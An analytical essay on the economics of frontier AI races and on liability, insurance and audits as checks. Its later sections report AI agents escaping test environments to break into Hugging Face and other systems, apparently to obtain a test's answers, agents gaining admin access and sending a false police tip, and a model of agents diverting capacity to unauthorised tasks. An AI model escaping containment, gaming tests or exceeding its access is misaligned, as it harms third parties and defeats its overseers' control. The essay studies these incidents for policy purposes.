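In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for the industry to "pace the frontier", that is, to slow the development of AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions can catch up. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon supported him. More than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement urging the US government to support an international effort to develop the necessary tools.

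The developers argue that slowing down alone may hand the lead to a rival and do little for safety, but that none would lose its place if they all slowed down. This is the argument to expect from companies that would prefer to be more careful but fear losing the market. Critics point out that government intervention could also protect today's leading companies from newcomers. Both can be true, since an agreement that makes AI safer could also make its members richer. The developers' willingness to accept outside inspection is a better guide to their motives than their support for a joint slowdown in principle, because inspection limits them as well as newcomers.

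Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, considers three developers starting with a model that automates machine-learning engineering and working towards one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Gan estimates that if they race, they get there in 18 months, with a 75% probability of a catastrophe on the way. If a common rule sets the share of compute that each may use for capability research, they take 69 months and the probability falls to 6%.

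None of these figures is an estimate of what will happen. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development. Gan assumed that racing developers put 50% of their compute into capability research and 5% into safety, then set the strength of competition to produce that split. The 69 months and the 6% follow from those inputs.

Slowing down reduces the danger because safety research continues in the meantime. In Gan's calibration, a year of that research cuts the danger at every later stage by 64%. Delay also means the world spends longer with models that are already dangerous, but in this calibration the benefit is larger.

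The common rule cuts capability research from 50% of compute to 0.06%. The developers still finish within six years because compute doubles every six months and a cut in research slows progress less than proportionally. Halving the research share, for example, lengthens the race from 18 months to only about 22. If the rule could delay the finish by no more than a year, the lowest probability of catastrophe it could achieve would be 47%.

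### Separating the contest from the shared danger

The three developers in Gan's model go faster than they would if they decided together, for two reasons. First, a catastrophe would wipe out the future profits of all three, but each counts only its own loss and ignores the externality that falls on its rivals. Second, they are competing for a commercial prize. Arriving earlier improves a developer's chance of winning it, but someone will win it whatever the pace, so the group gains nothing by hurrying.

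Gan measures danger as a *hazard*, a rate that adds up month by month. A developer accepts another month of delay only if it reduces the total hazard by at least

*N* × (*r* + *c*)

where *N* is the number of developers, *r* is the cost of receiving all profits a month later, and *c* is what a month's lead is worth in the contest. With three developers, *r* at 0.25% and *c* at 2.5%, the threshold is 3 × 2.75%, or about 8.3%. A reduction that large would take the probability of catastrophe from 75% to about 73%.

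Removing the contest sets *c* to zero. Making each developer count everybody's losses replaces *N* with 1. The table shows the effect of each change alone and of both together. Gan's formula for arrival dates gives the 37 months.

| Forces at work | Hazard reduction needed for a month's delay | Compute for capability research | Months to finish | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
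| Contest and uncounted losses | 8.3% | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Contest only | 2.75% | 3.1% | 37 | 33% |
| Uncounted losses only | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| Neither (common rule) | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |

Removing the contest first lowers the probability from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the total fall. If we first make developers count everybody's losses, removing the contest lowers it only from 33% to 6%, which is 39% of the total fall. The order matters because the two forces multiply. A developer that ignores two thirds of the losses behaves as if its gain from speed were three times as large, so removing either force also weakens the other.

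Averaged over both orders, competition accounts for 65% of the fall. If the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the average drops to 44%, and the uncounted losses matter more. The 91% comes from using the higher probability and the order that gives competition the larger share, so it is not enough to show that competition is nearly the whole problem.

The model also has a limit as an explanation. If the probability at full speed is below about 12%, no strength of competition leads developers to put half their compute into capability research. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher gives 5% to 10%, though those surveys don't assume a race at full speed.

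The common rule in these calculations maximises the three companies' combined expected profit, without counting the public's losses. Including those losses would favour going even slower, though customers' gains from better models would favour going faster.

### What one developer or a bigger safety budget can achieve

A single careful developer reduces the risk much less than the common rule does. If one of the three cuts its capability research to 0.06%, the other two cut theirs only from 50% to 35%, and the probability of catastrophe falls to 57%. This reduction is 27% as large as the one the common rule achieves.

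Spending more on safety also works less well in a race. If every developer had to use 25% of its compute for safety, developers would raise the share for capability research from 50% to 75%, leaving none for customers. The probability of catastrophe would fall to 54%, compared with 4.1% if they also followed a common rule on research. The voluntary accord that AI companies signed at the White House in September 2026 sets no limit on speed, so Gan expects that it will not slow the race.

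More competitors make the race faster. The probability is 53% with two developers and 81% with four, at least if each newcomer has as much compute as the others.

Publishing all capability research immediately would have the same effect on the pace as the common rule. Nobody could get ahead, and a developer that sped up would move everybody, including itself, closer to the danger. Free riding is useful here because a developer has less reason to hurry if its rivals share the result. In practice, developers would keep some findings private, and the published ones would also reach foreign rivals, which Gan leaves out.

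### When a mutual slowdown can last

In Gan's model, developers choose a research share once and can't change it, so they can't respond when a rival breaks a promise. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two companies can change speed at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a steady pace, slower than the companies' top speed. A disaster can happen only while the more advanced company is ahead of safety knowledge, and it ends both companies' profits.

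Suppose that developing at full speed raises a company's profit at a rate of 60% a year and lowers its rival's at a rate of 40%. Safety knowledge advances at half that speed. If both companies develop at full speed, their profits grow by 20% a year. If both keep pace with safety knowledge, their profits grow by 10%. The risk of disaster is constant whenever either company is ahead of safety knowledge.

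| Yearly hazard when ahead of safety | What can last |
|---|---|
| Below 10% | Only racing |
| 10% to 30% | Racing or pacing |
| Above 30% | Pacing, but not permanent racing |

If the hazard is below 10%, the companies gain more from racing than they lose, so they wouldn't want an agreement to slow down even if somebody could enforce it, though outsiders might badly want one. Between 10% and 30%, both companies would be better off if both slowed down, but neither wants to do so alone, because it would give up 30 percentage points of growth to avoid a smaller hazard. Above 30%, slowing down is worthwhile for a company even if its rival never does.

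In the middle range, each company keeps to the slower pace because its rival would otherwise start racing again. This works only if the rival finds out in time, but developers can use a new model internally for months before the public sees it. If the hazard is 12% a year and companies discount future profits at 25%, pacing can last only if a company discovers its rival's speed-up within about eight months. At a hazard of 20%, pacing could survive a delay in detection of more than three and a half years, because a renewed race would hurt both companies more. Besides checking safety, evaluators working inside the companies could shorten this delay, which gives each developer a reason to trust the others.

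Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches the much gloomier conclusion that a worse catastrophe does nothing to restrain the race. Tan's players expect their rival to deploy a dangerous system if they don't. They would suffer the same catastrophe either way, so its size doesn't affect their choice, but the prize for going first does.

The disagreement is mostly about whether one company's restraint makes a catastrophe less likely. Fudenberg and Koh argue that it does, because the danger depends on the most advanced company, and that company can stop. Restraint helps much less if several others are close behind and will carry on regardless. Tan proposes making whoever deploys pay for the harm and sharing the winner's prize, which would weaken the two forces that Gan separates. Liability for a true catastrophe would have to deter companies in advance, since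 Tan accepts that nobody could enforce it afterwards.

### An experiment with a race

These models assume that companies calculate well. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) observed how people behave. Online participants played in pairs as competing companies and chose between safe and unsafe development in each round. A safe choice moved a player forward one step, and an unsafe choice one and a half. An unsafe choice also earned 1.4 more points that round, whatever the rival did. Races lasted nine rounds on average, but players didn't know when theirs would end. The winner received 100 points.

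Choosing unsafe exposed the player to a setback in which she would lose everything she had earned. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which she had chosen unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), who had language models play the same game in *Humans Are More Diverse*, stress that only a winner or tied winner faced this risk, so a loser kept her points however often she had chosen unsafe.

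Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered two hypotheses, and their results supported neither. Participants chose the unsafe option about as often when the maximum risk was 90% as when it was 60%. Their general attitude to risk, measured in a separate task, didn't predict their choices.

The rules may partly explain the first result. In a nine-round race against an opponent who always plays safe, a player who also plays safe ties and scores 59 points. If she chooses unsafe just once, she wins outright, with only a 10% chance of a setback even in the riskiest version, and can expect about 99 points. A little unsafe play therefore raised a player's expected score considerably under every condition.

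The researchers then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. The clearest was that people responded to their rival's last move. For a player who was level with the rival and had just played safe, the odds of choosing unsafe were 1.8 to 1.9 times as high if the rival had just played unsafe. People whose first choice was unsafe also tended to make more unsafe choices later.

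The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players had played safe, each step of lead reduced the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter in one of the two full versions of the analysis (p = 0.048), but the effect was not significant in the other (p = 0.113). After a round in which only the player had chosen unsafely, the estimates point slightly the other way. All of these patterns come from exploratory analysis and need a new experiment to confirm them. They also don't prove that one player's move caused the other's, since each choice depended on everything that had happened earlier in the race.

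The whole risk in the experiment fell on the player who took it, so the results don't show whether people neglect harm to outsiders. They show that competition can accompany a lot of risk-taking even without an externality. Making the setback fall on a third participant outside the race would show how much more risk people take when someone else bears the setback.

### Will customers insist on safety?

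Developers may already have a reason to make their systems safe, because businesses don't want unreliable AI. Tsoy's model supports this for everyday mistakes whose losses fall on the customer, but it assumes that the customer knows how safe the AI is.

Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI*, tested whether people can tell good AI systems from bad ones. Participants made decisions, such as whether a hotel review was fake, and could delegate each one to a system they picked from a pool of ten. Without information about quality, they used AI too little when bad systems were rare and too much when bad systems were common. When shown each system's accuracy, participants avoided most of the bad ones, even though they still couldn't see how good each system's data were. The improvement was large enough to offset a doubling in the number of bad systems.

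This suggests that simple labels could help buyers reward better systems. But even participants who saw both measures of quality delegated only about 58% of their decisions to systems that were right 90% of the time.

Customers can also judge a model's accuracy much more easily than its alignment. They can count wrong answers, and a large company can run its own tests before it buys, but these checks do little to reveal a model that behaves well in ordinary use and dangerously in rare situations. Customers may therefore push developers towards the reliability they can measure, and a developer with a fixed budget could meet that demand by spending less on alignment.

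Reputation has similar limits. As with other software, it makes a developer more careful only if customers can tell whose product caused the harm, care about it, and have a better alternative. TJ Maxx's profit still rose after its data breach. An accident could also damage trust in every AI company, and the careless developer would ignore the damage to its rivals, which is another externality. Reputation does least to prevent the worst outcomes, because a catastrophe that ends a company's business leaves it no customers to lose.

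### If nobody knows how to align a model

The objection that developers lack the necessary knowledge is harder to answer. Incentives can explain a failure only if a known remedy goes unused. Researchers don't yet have a reliable way to make very capable models do what people intend, so even a developer that had to bear every loss its models caused might not know what to fund. In this respect, alignment may be more like finding unknown bugs than like turning on HTTPS.

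Incentives affect how much people learn about aligning models, because somebody has to pay for the research. A developer that publishes an alignment method also benefits its rivals. If it keeps the method secret, it may gain an advantage, but its rivals' models remain dangerous. This is a good argument for public funding of alignment research, which would be useful even if developers faced full liability.

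The race would stay dangerous even with better safety knowledge. In Gan's model, making safety research 25% more productive would cut the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 63% if developers kept the same speed, but they respond by racing faster, so the probability falls only to 66%. Fudenberg and Koh find a more encouraging effect, because when safety knowledge advances faster, companies give up less growth by waiting for it. In the earlier example, if safety knowledge advanced at three quarters of full speed instead of half, pacing could last at a yearly hazard of 5% instead of 10%.

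Slowing down depends just as much on what researchers can learn. If safety research taught nothing in Gan's model, delay would only expose people to dangerous AI models for longer, and developers would not slow down, whether they were racing or following a common rule. Anyone who argues for a pause therefore has to show that developers would keep to it and that researchers would learn something useful during it.

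## AI agents that break into outside companies: who pays and who can be made to pay

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for download. They were apparently looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that they spent about two and a half days inside Hugging Face's systems and that the only customer content they accessed was five datasets.

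Economic models of AI races assume that developers ignore much of the harm they do to others. This intrusion can be used to check that assumption, because the developer, the victim and many of the precautions are known.

### Who paid for the July intrusion

Hugging Face bore the immediate cost. Its engineers had to stop the agents and work out what they had done. The engineers first tried Anthropic's AI, but its safeguards misclassified their request as one for help carrying out an attack, so they switched to an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, according to The Indian Express's *After Hugging Face was attacked by AI agents*.

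Hugging Face may also have gained from the publicity. In the two weeks after the hack, the amount of data people uploaded to its library rose by 58%, and potential buyers later showed interest in the company. Uploads might have risen anyway, and most victims of an intrusion couldn't expect a similar benefit.

Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, asked OpenAI for computing power instead of suing (TechSpot, *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack*). He wanted $100 million worth, along with complete records of what the agents did. OpenAI had agreed to neither by 27 July (Constantin, 2026, *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI*). November's news reports on the lawsuits don't mention a payment either.

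### Who could have prevented it

Both companies could have prevented the attack. Hugging Face had two flaws in the software that processes its datasets. OpenAI ran a powerful research model with reduced safeguards in a test environment that it could get out of. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November and called the attack "entirely foreseeable", according to CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026).

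OpenAI was probably the least-cost avoider, the party that could have prevented the harm at the lowest cost. Suppose it could isolate its tests properly for $5 million, while 1,000 companies that its agents might attack would each have to spend $50,000 on extra defences. Isolation would cost a tenth of the $50 million that those companies would spend in total. But Hugging Face also had reason to fix its flaws, because ordinary criminals could have used them too. If a developer had to pay for every loss regardless of what the victim did, victims would have less reason to fix such flaws. A court can limit this moral hazard by reducing a careless victim's compensation.

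In August OpenAI said it was isolating its test environments better, restricting internet access, tightening control over its models' weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) and monitoring more. Most of these precautions were already known, which fits the explanation that OpenAI had lacked the incentive to take them earlier. But no court had made OpenAI pay anything, so it must have had other reasons to act, such as its reputation or the fear of lawsuits.

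The changes didn't prevent another escape on 20 September, when an agent in a training run reached an outside chatbot. California alleges that OpenAI detected this within minutes, but that the run continued for two more hours until human reviewers intervened. Even if containing a capable agent is technically hard, stopping a run automatically after an alarm is much easier, though the developer would lose training time to false alarms.

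One allegation is harder to explain by externalities. TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* reports that some agents gained administrator access to critical systems at OpenAI itself. If so, OpenAI had a lot to lose from weak containment and still didn't keep them out. It may have been overconfident, or in too much of a hurry to protect its own systems.

### The other intrusions

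California's complaint also describes incidents involving Australian government websites, the Wikimedia Foundation (which runs Wikipedia) and RubyGems, a repository of free code. Agents allegedly also entered foreign government databases containing health information. Such an intrusion could harm patients who never learn which company's agent was responsible.

Anthropic has had this problem too. In October its models tried to access government sites, and one sent a false homicide tip to the Philadelphia police, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. Sending a false tip costs almost nothing, but taxpayers pay for the investigation. In November Arizona's attorney general announced a criminal investigation of OpenAI and other AI companies because AI agents had apparently got into banks, according to 24 Chasa's *Аризона разследва OpenAI заради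 опасения от атаки на техни ботове срещу банки*, a Bulgarian article that cites Reuters. She didn't name the banks, and the investigation may not lead to charges.

Nobody outside the companies knows how much harm agents have done. California says OpenAI had publicly reported 27 incidents in which it lost control of its agents, but told investigators there had been more than 80. Some of these incidents may have harmed nobody outside OpenAI, but victims who never hear of an intrusion can't ask for compensation. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office reports that a coalition of 15 states has demanded more openness from OpenAI (*Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). On 16 September OpenAI published a framework for disclosing incidents and promised to put transparency first even when it is unsure how important an incident is.

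In CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI's spokesperson objects that the lawsuit singles the company out over a challenge every major AI lab has identified. That objection is a good reason to make rules for the whole industry, but it doesn't settle who should pay for the damage at Hugging Face.

### Can market prices restrain an AI agent?

An AI agent that pursues its own task uses computing capacity its owner could have used to make money. Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, asks whether this cost can keep agents in check. Pinter, an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, models firms that each give an agent some capacity *A*. The owner knows what the agent wants but can't control how it divides the capacity between useful work and an unauthorised task, such as passing a test without solving the intended problem.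 The agent diverts the amount *b* that maximises

*m* × profit(*A* − *b*) + *f*(*b*)

Here *f*(*b*) is the agent's score on the unauthorised task, which rises by less with each extra unit diverted. The agent also values the firm's expected profit, but a disaster that hits all firms could destroy part of it. If the disaster has probability *q* and leaves a fraction *ρ* of output, firms can expect to keep a share *m* = 1 − *q* + *ρq* of their profit.

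If every agent diverts a fifth of its capacity, workers have less useful AI work to build on, so firms want fewer workers and wages fall. Lower wages make the remaining AI work more profitable, which gives an agent that values profit a stronger reason not to divert more.

The table shows how large this effect could be if 1% more labour raises output by 0.6% and 1% more useful AI work raises it by 0.3%.

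| After agents divert a fifth of capacity | Agent's reward for one more unit of useful work |
|---|---|
| Wages stay the same | 6% higher than before |
| Wages fall by 6.5% | 17% higher |
| Wages fall, and there is a 20% chance of losing three quarters of output | 0.6% lower |

In the last row, *m* is 0.85, which cancels the benefit of lower wages. The disaster reduces profits but not the agent's score on its own task, so a greater risk of it makes useful work less attractive by comparison.

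The economy can therefore settle at either of two levels of diversion. If agents divert little, the risk of disaster is low and useful work remains attractive, whereas if they divert a lot, the risk is high and they have less reason to stop. No single owner can noticeably change the shared risk, so owners ignore it when they buy more AI capacity. In Pinter's one-sector economy, under certain conditions, people would be better off if all owners cut capacity slightly. With two sectors, the opposite can be true, and a charge on AI capacity in the wrong sector does harm.

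Owners can also pay to check what their agents do. If every firm checks more without changing its capacity, wages rise and useful AI work becomes less profitable, which offsets part of the benefit of checking. Shifting money from extra capacity to checking can still make people better off.

The restraint works only if the agent values profit. Pinter suggests it might, for example because the firm's revenue pays for the agent's computing power. But agents taking a test have nothing to sell, so falling wages would have done little to restrain the ones that attacked Hugging Face. The model is better suited to agents doing ordinary work.

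To gauge the size of the problem, Pinter asked AI models for plausible parameter values. Their central answers implied little diversion and little added danger from the common risk, at least for now. The values are guesses rather than measurements, and they come from the kind of system whose behaviour is in question.

### Liability for what an agent does

The lawsuits of 2026 are mostly meant to change what developers do, and none of the main ones would compensate Hugging Face. On 29 September, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a public interest law group, sued to stop OpenAI from causing further unauthorised access to computers. LASST calls OpenAI's "insistence on externalizing the harms" an unfair business practice (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI says the case has no merit (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks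 court to stop its AI agents hacking again*).

In October eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws. On 12 November nonprofits asked a California court to freeze advanced AI development at five companies (Atkins, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Suit To Halt 'Insane' AI Development*). California filed its own lawsuit four days later. These cases are too recent to have settled who is liable.

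California wants penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. If the court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, they would pay $400,000 together, which is trivial for a company of OpenAI's size. If it counted each of the roughly 17,600 actions that investigators recovered from the Hugging Face intrusion, they would pay $88 million. The deterrent effect depends largely on how the court counts. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that the state also wants to force the company to adopt monitoring systems and secure test environments, which might cost it more than either sum.

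Proving who caused the July intrusion was unusually easy, because OpenAI admitted that its models were responsible. In other cases the victim may see only that somebody entered its systems, while the developer has the records of what its agents did. British bank customers faced the same difficulty when they disputed cash-machine withdrawals. California complains that OpenAI has answered its subpoenas mostly with public information and redacted messages. Courts could presume that an agent caused the loss if its developer failed to hand over the records, just as the EU's product liability directive presumes that a product is defective in such cases. That would give developers a reason to keep good records.

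A 2025 California law prevents defendants from escaping liability by arguing that the AI acted on its own, but a claimant still has to prove the rest of the case. LASST relies partly on the state's law against unauthorised computer access, and alleges that people at OpenAI caused the intrusion either knowingly or in "willful blindness". If only actual knowledge counted, a developer could reduce its liability by watching its agents less.

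Liability deters firms least when the potential losses are largest. A firm is *judgment-proof* if it can't pay the damages a court could award, so the threat of those damages doesn't fully deter it. Suppose a developer has assets of $100 billion and a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe that costs others $1 trillion. The expected harm is $10 billion, but the developer can lose at most its own assets, so its expected liability is only $1 billion. It therefore wouldn't spend $3 billion on a precaution that removed the risk.

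### Insurance

Compulsory insurance could change that developer's decision. Suppose the law requires the developer to carry $300 billion of cover, and the insurer charges a premium equal to the expected payout, which is $3 billion without the precaution. The developer would still lose its own $100 billion in a catastrophe, because the insurance wouldn't cover all the harm.

| Arrangement | Developer's saving from the precaution | Does it spend the $3 billion? |
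|---|---|---|
| Liability alone | $1 billion | No |
| Insurance, and the insurer lowers the premium after checking | $4 billion | Yes |
| Insurance, but the insurer doesn't check | $1 billion | No |

This works only if the insurer checks the precaution, as with cyber insurance. The insurer would also need to be able to pay $300 billion, and private insurers may not be willing to take on that much risk.

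Cristian Trout's *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* sets two broad conditions for insurance to reduce harm. First, the company must have reasons to take too little care without insurance, for example because it is judgment-proof (unable to pay the damages it could owe), racing its rivals or overconfident. Second, the insurer must increase the company's care by more than the cover reduces it. Insurers can do this by adjusting premiums, refusing cover, making companies bear part of each loss or paying for safety research.

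Trout expects insurance to help most with catastrophes that hit people other than the company's customers, since customers already put some pressure on companies to make safe products. He doubts suitable insurance will appear without government action. He recommends requiring a few large developers to insure against catastrophes only, preferably with a single specialised *mutual*, an insurer owned by the companies it covers. A *pure captive*, an insurer owned by the one company it covers, wouldn't satisfy the requirement, because that company would still carry its own risk. He also thinks insurance works best when the law holds developers liable without proof of fault.

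Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an AI insurer. It didn't fund the research, but the industry could gain from compulsory cover.

A mutual insurer, owned by the AI developers it covers, would make each developer bear part of the losses its rivals cause, so members would have a reason to inspect one another. But they could also agree to inspect each other leniently, or set terms that keep newcomers out, so a regulator would have to watch for both.

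*The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025), by Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, draws more sceptical lessons from cybersecurity, where insurers struggled to agree on minimum standards and lacked good data. Trout himself notes that critics, including Schwarcz in earlier work with Kenneth Abraham, have found that insurers underprice risks to win customers and encourage those customers to tick boxes or hide information.

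The disagreement depends largely on whether a single compulsory insurer would avoid these problems. Such an insurer wouldn't lose customers by asking for more precautions, but it would have even less data than cyber insurers, because no AI catastrophe has yet produced claims to learn from. The record of cyber insurance is therefore strong evidence against relying on ordinary, competing insurers, but weaker evidence against Trout's proposal.

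Since January 2026, American insurers have also been able to use standard clauses to exclude losses caused by generative AI from general liability policies. An exclusion removes the moral hazard of insurance, because a developer that can afford the loss must bear it itself. But no insurer then checks the developer's precautions, and if the developer can't pay, the victims bear the loss.

### Audits

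An auditor could find problems before anybody gets hurt. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, has told Congress that many developers control models under test mainly by having other AI systems watch them or by giving them written instructions. An auditor could check whether a developer has stronger controls than these, and whether an alarm stops a run automatically. With access to internal records, the auditor would also see incidents that the company hasn't published.

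AI developers could look for lenient auditors, much as software vendors did when they paid for their own security certificates. California's 2025 law on frontier AI required large developers to publish how they use outside assessors, but let them decide whether to hire any, and whom. Any audit requirement in California or Illinois will be weaker if the developer chooses and pays the auditor, as companies normally do.

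A regulator could instead assign auditors and pay them from a fee on all large developers, so that an auditor couldn't lose its next contract by being strict. Making auditors liable for negligent reports would add some pressure to be careful, though a small auditing firm would run out of money long before it had paid for the damage from a catastrophe.

The few people who understand frontier models well enough to audit them may hope to work for a developer later. Assigning auditors wouldn't remove that conflict of interest. Publishing their reports would help more, because other experts could then criticise lenient ones.

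### The White House accord and the FTC

On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip company Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Gan describes it as a voluntary commitment, without penalties, to four layers of safety controls and audits. The Associated Press reported that the terms include internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee.

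Signatories pay for their own controls, but the accord doesn't make them pay outsiders for harm. A company that skimps on these controls breaks a promise and risks its reputation, but that risk is a weak deterrent when the public can't see what the company does. Anthropic's October incidents happened after it signed, but they aren't good evidence that the accord has failed, because new controls could take months to set up.

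News that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was investigating AI developers came one day after the signing (Ruberry, 2026, *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*). In October the FTC confirmed that it had sent subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. It reportedly wants documents about security incidents, safeguards and marketing, and plans to seek testimony from top executives.

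The FTC is looking at possible harm to consumers, which doesn't easily describe an attack on a company like Hugging Face. But American law also forbids companies to deceive their customers, so a developer that advertises safeguards and doesn't maintain them could face a case, even though the accord itself has no penalties. That gives developers a reason to keep their promises, but also to make them vaguer.
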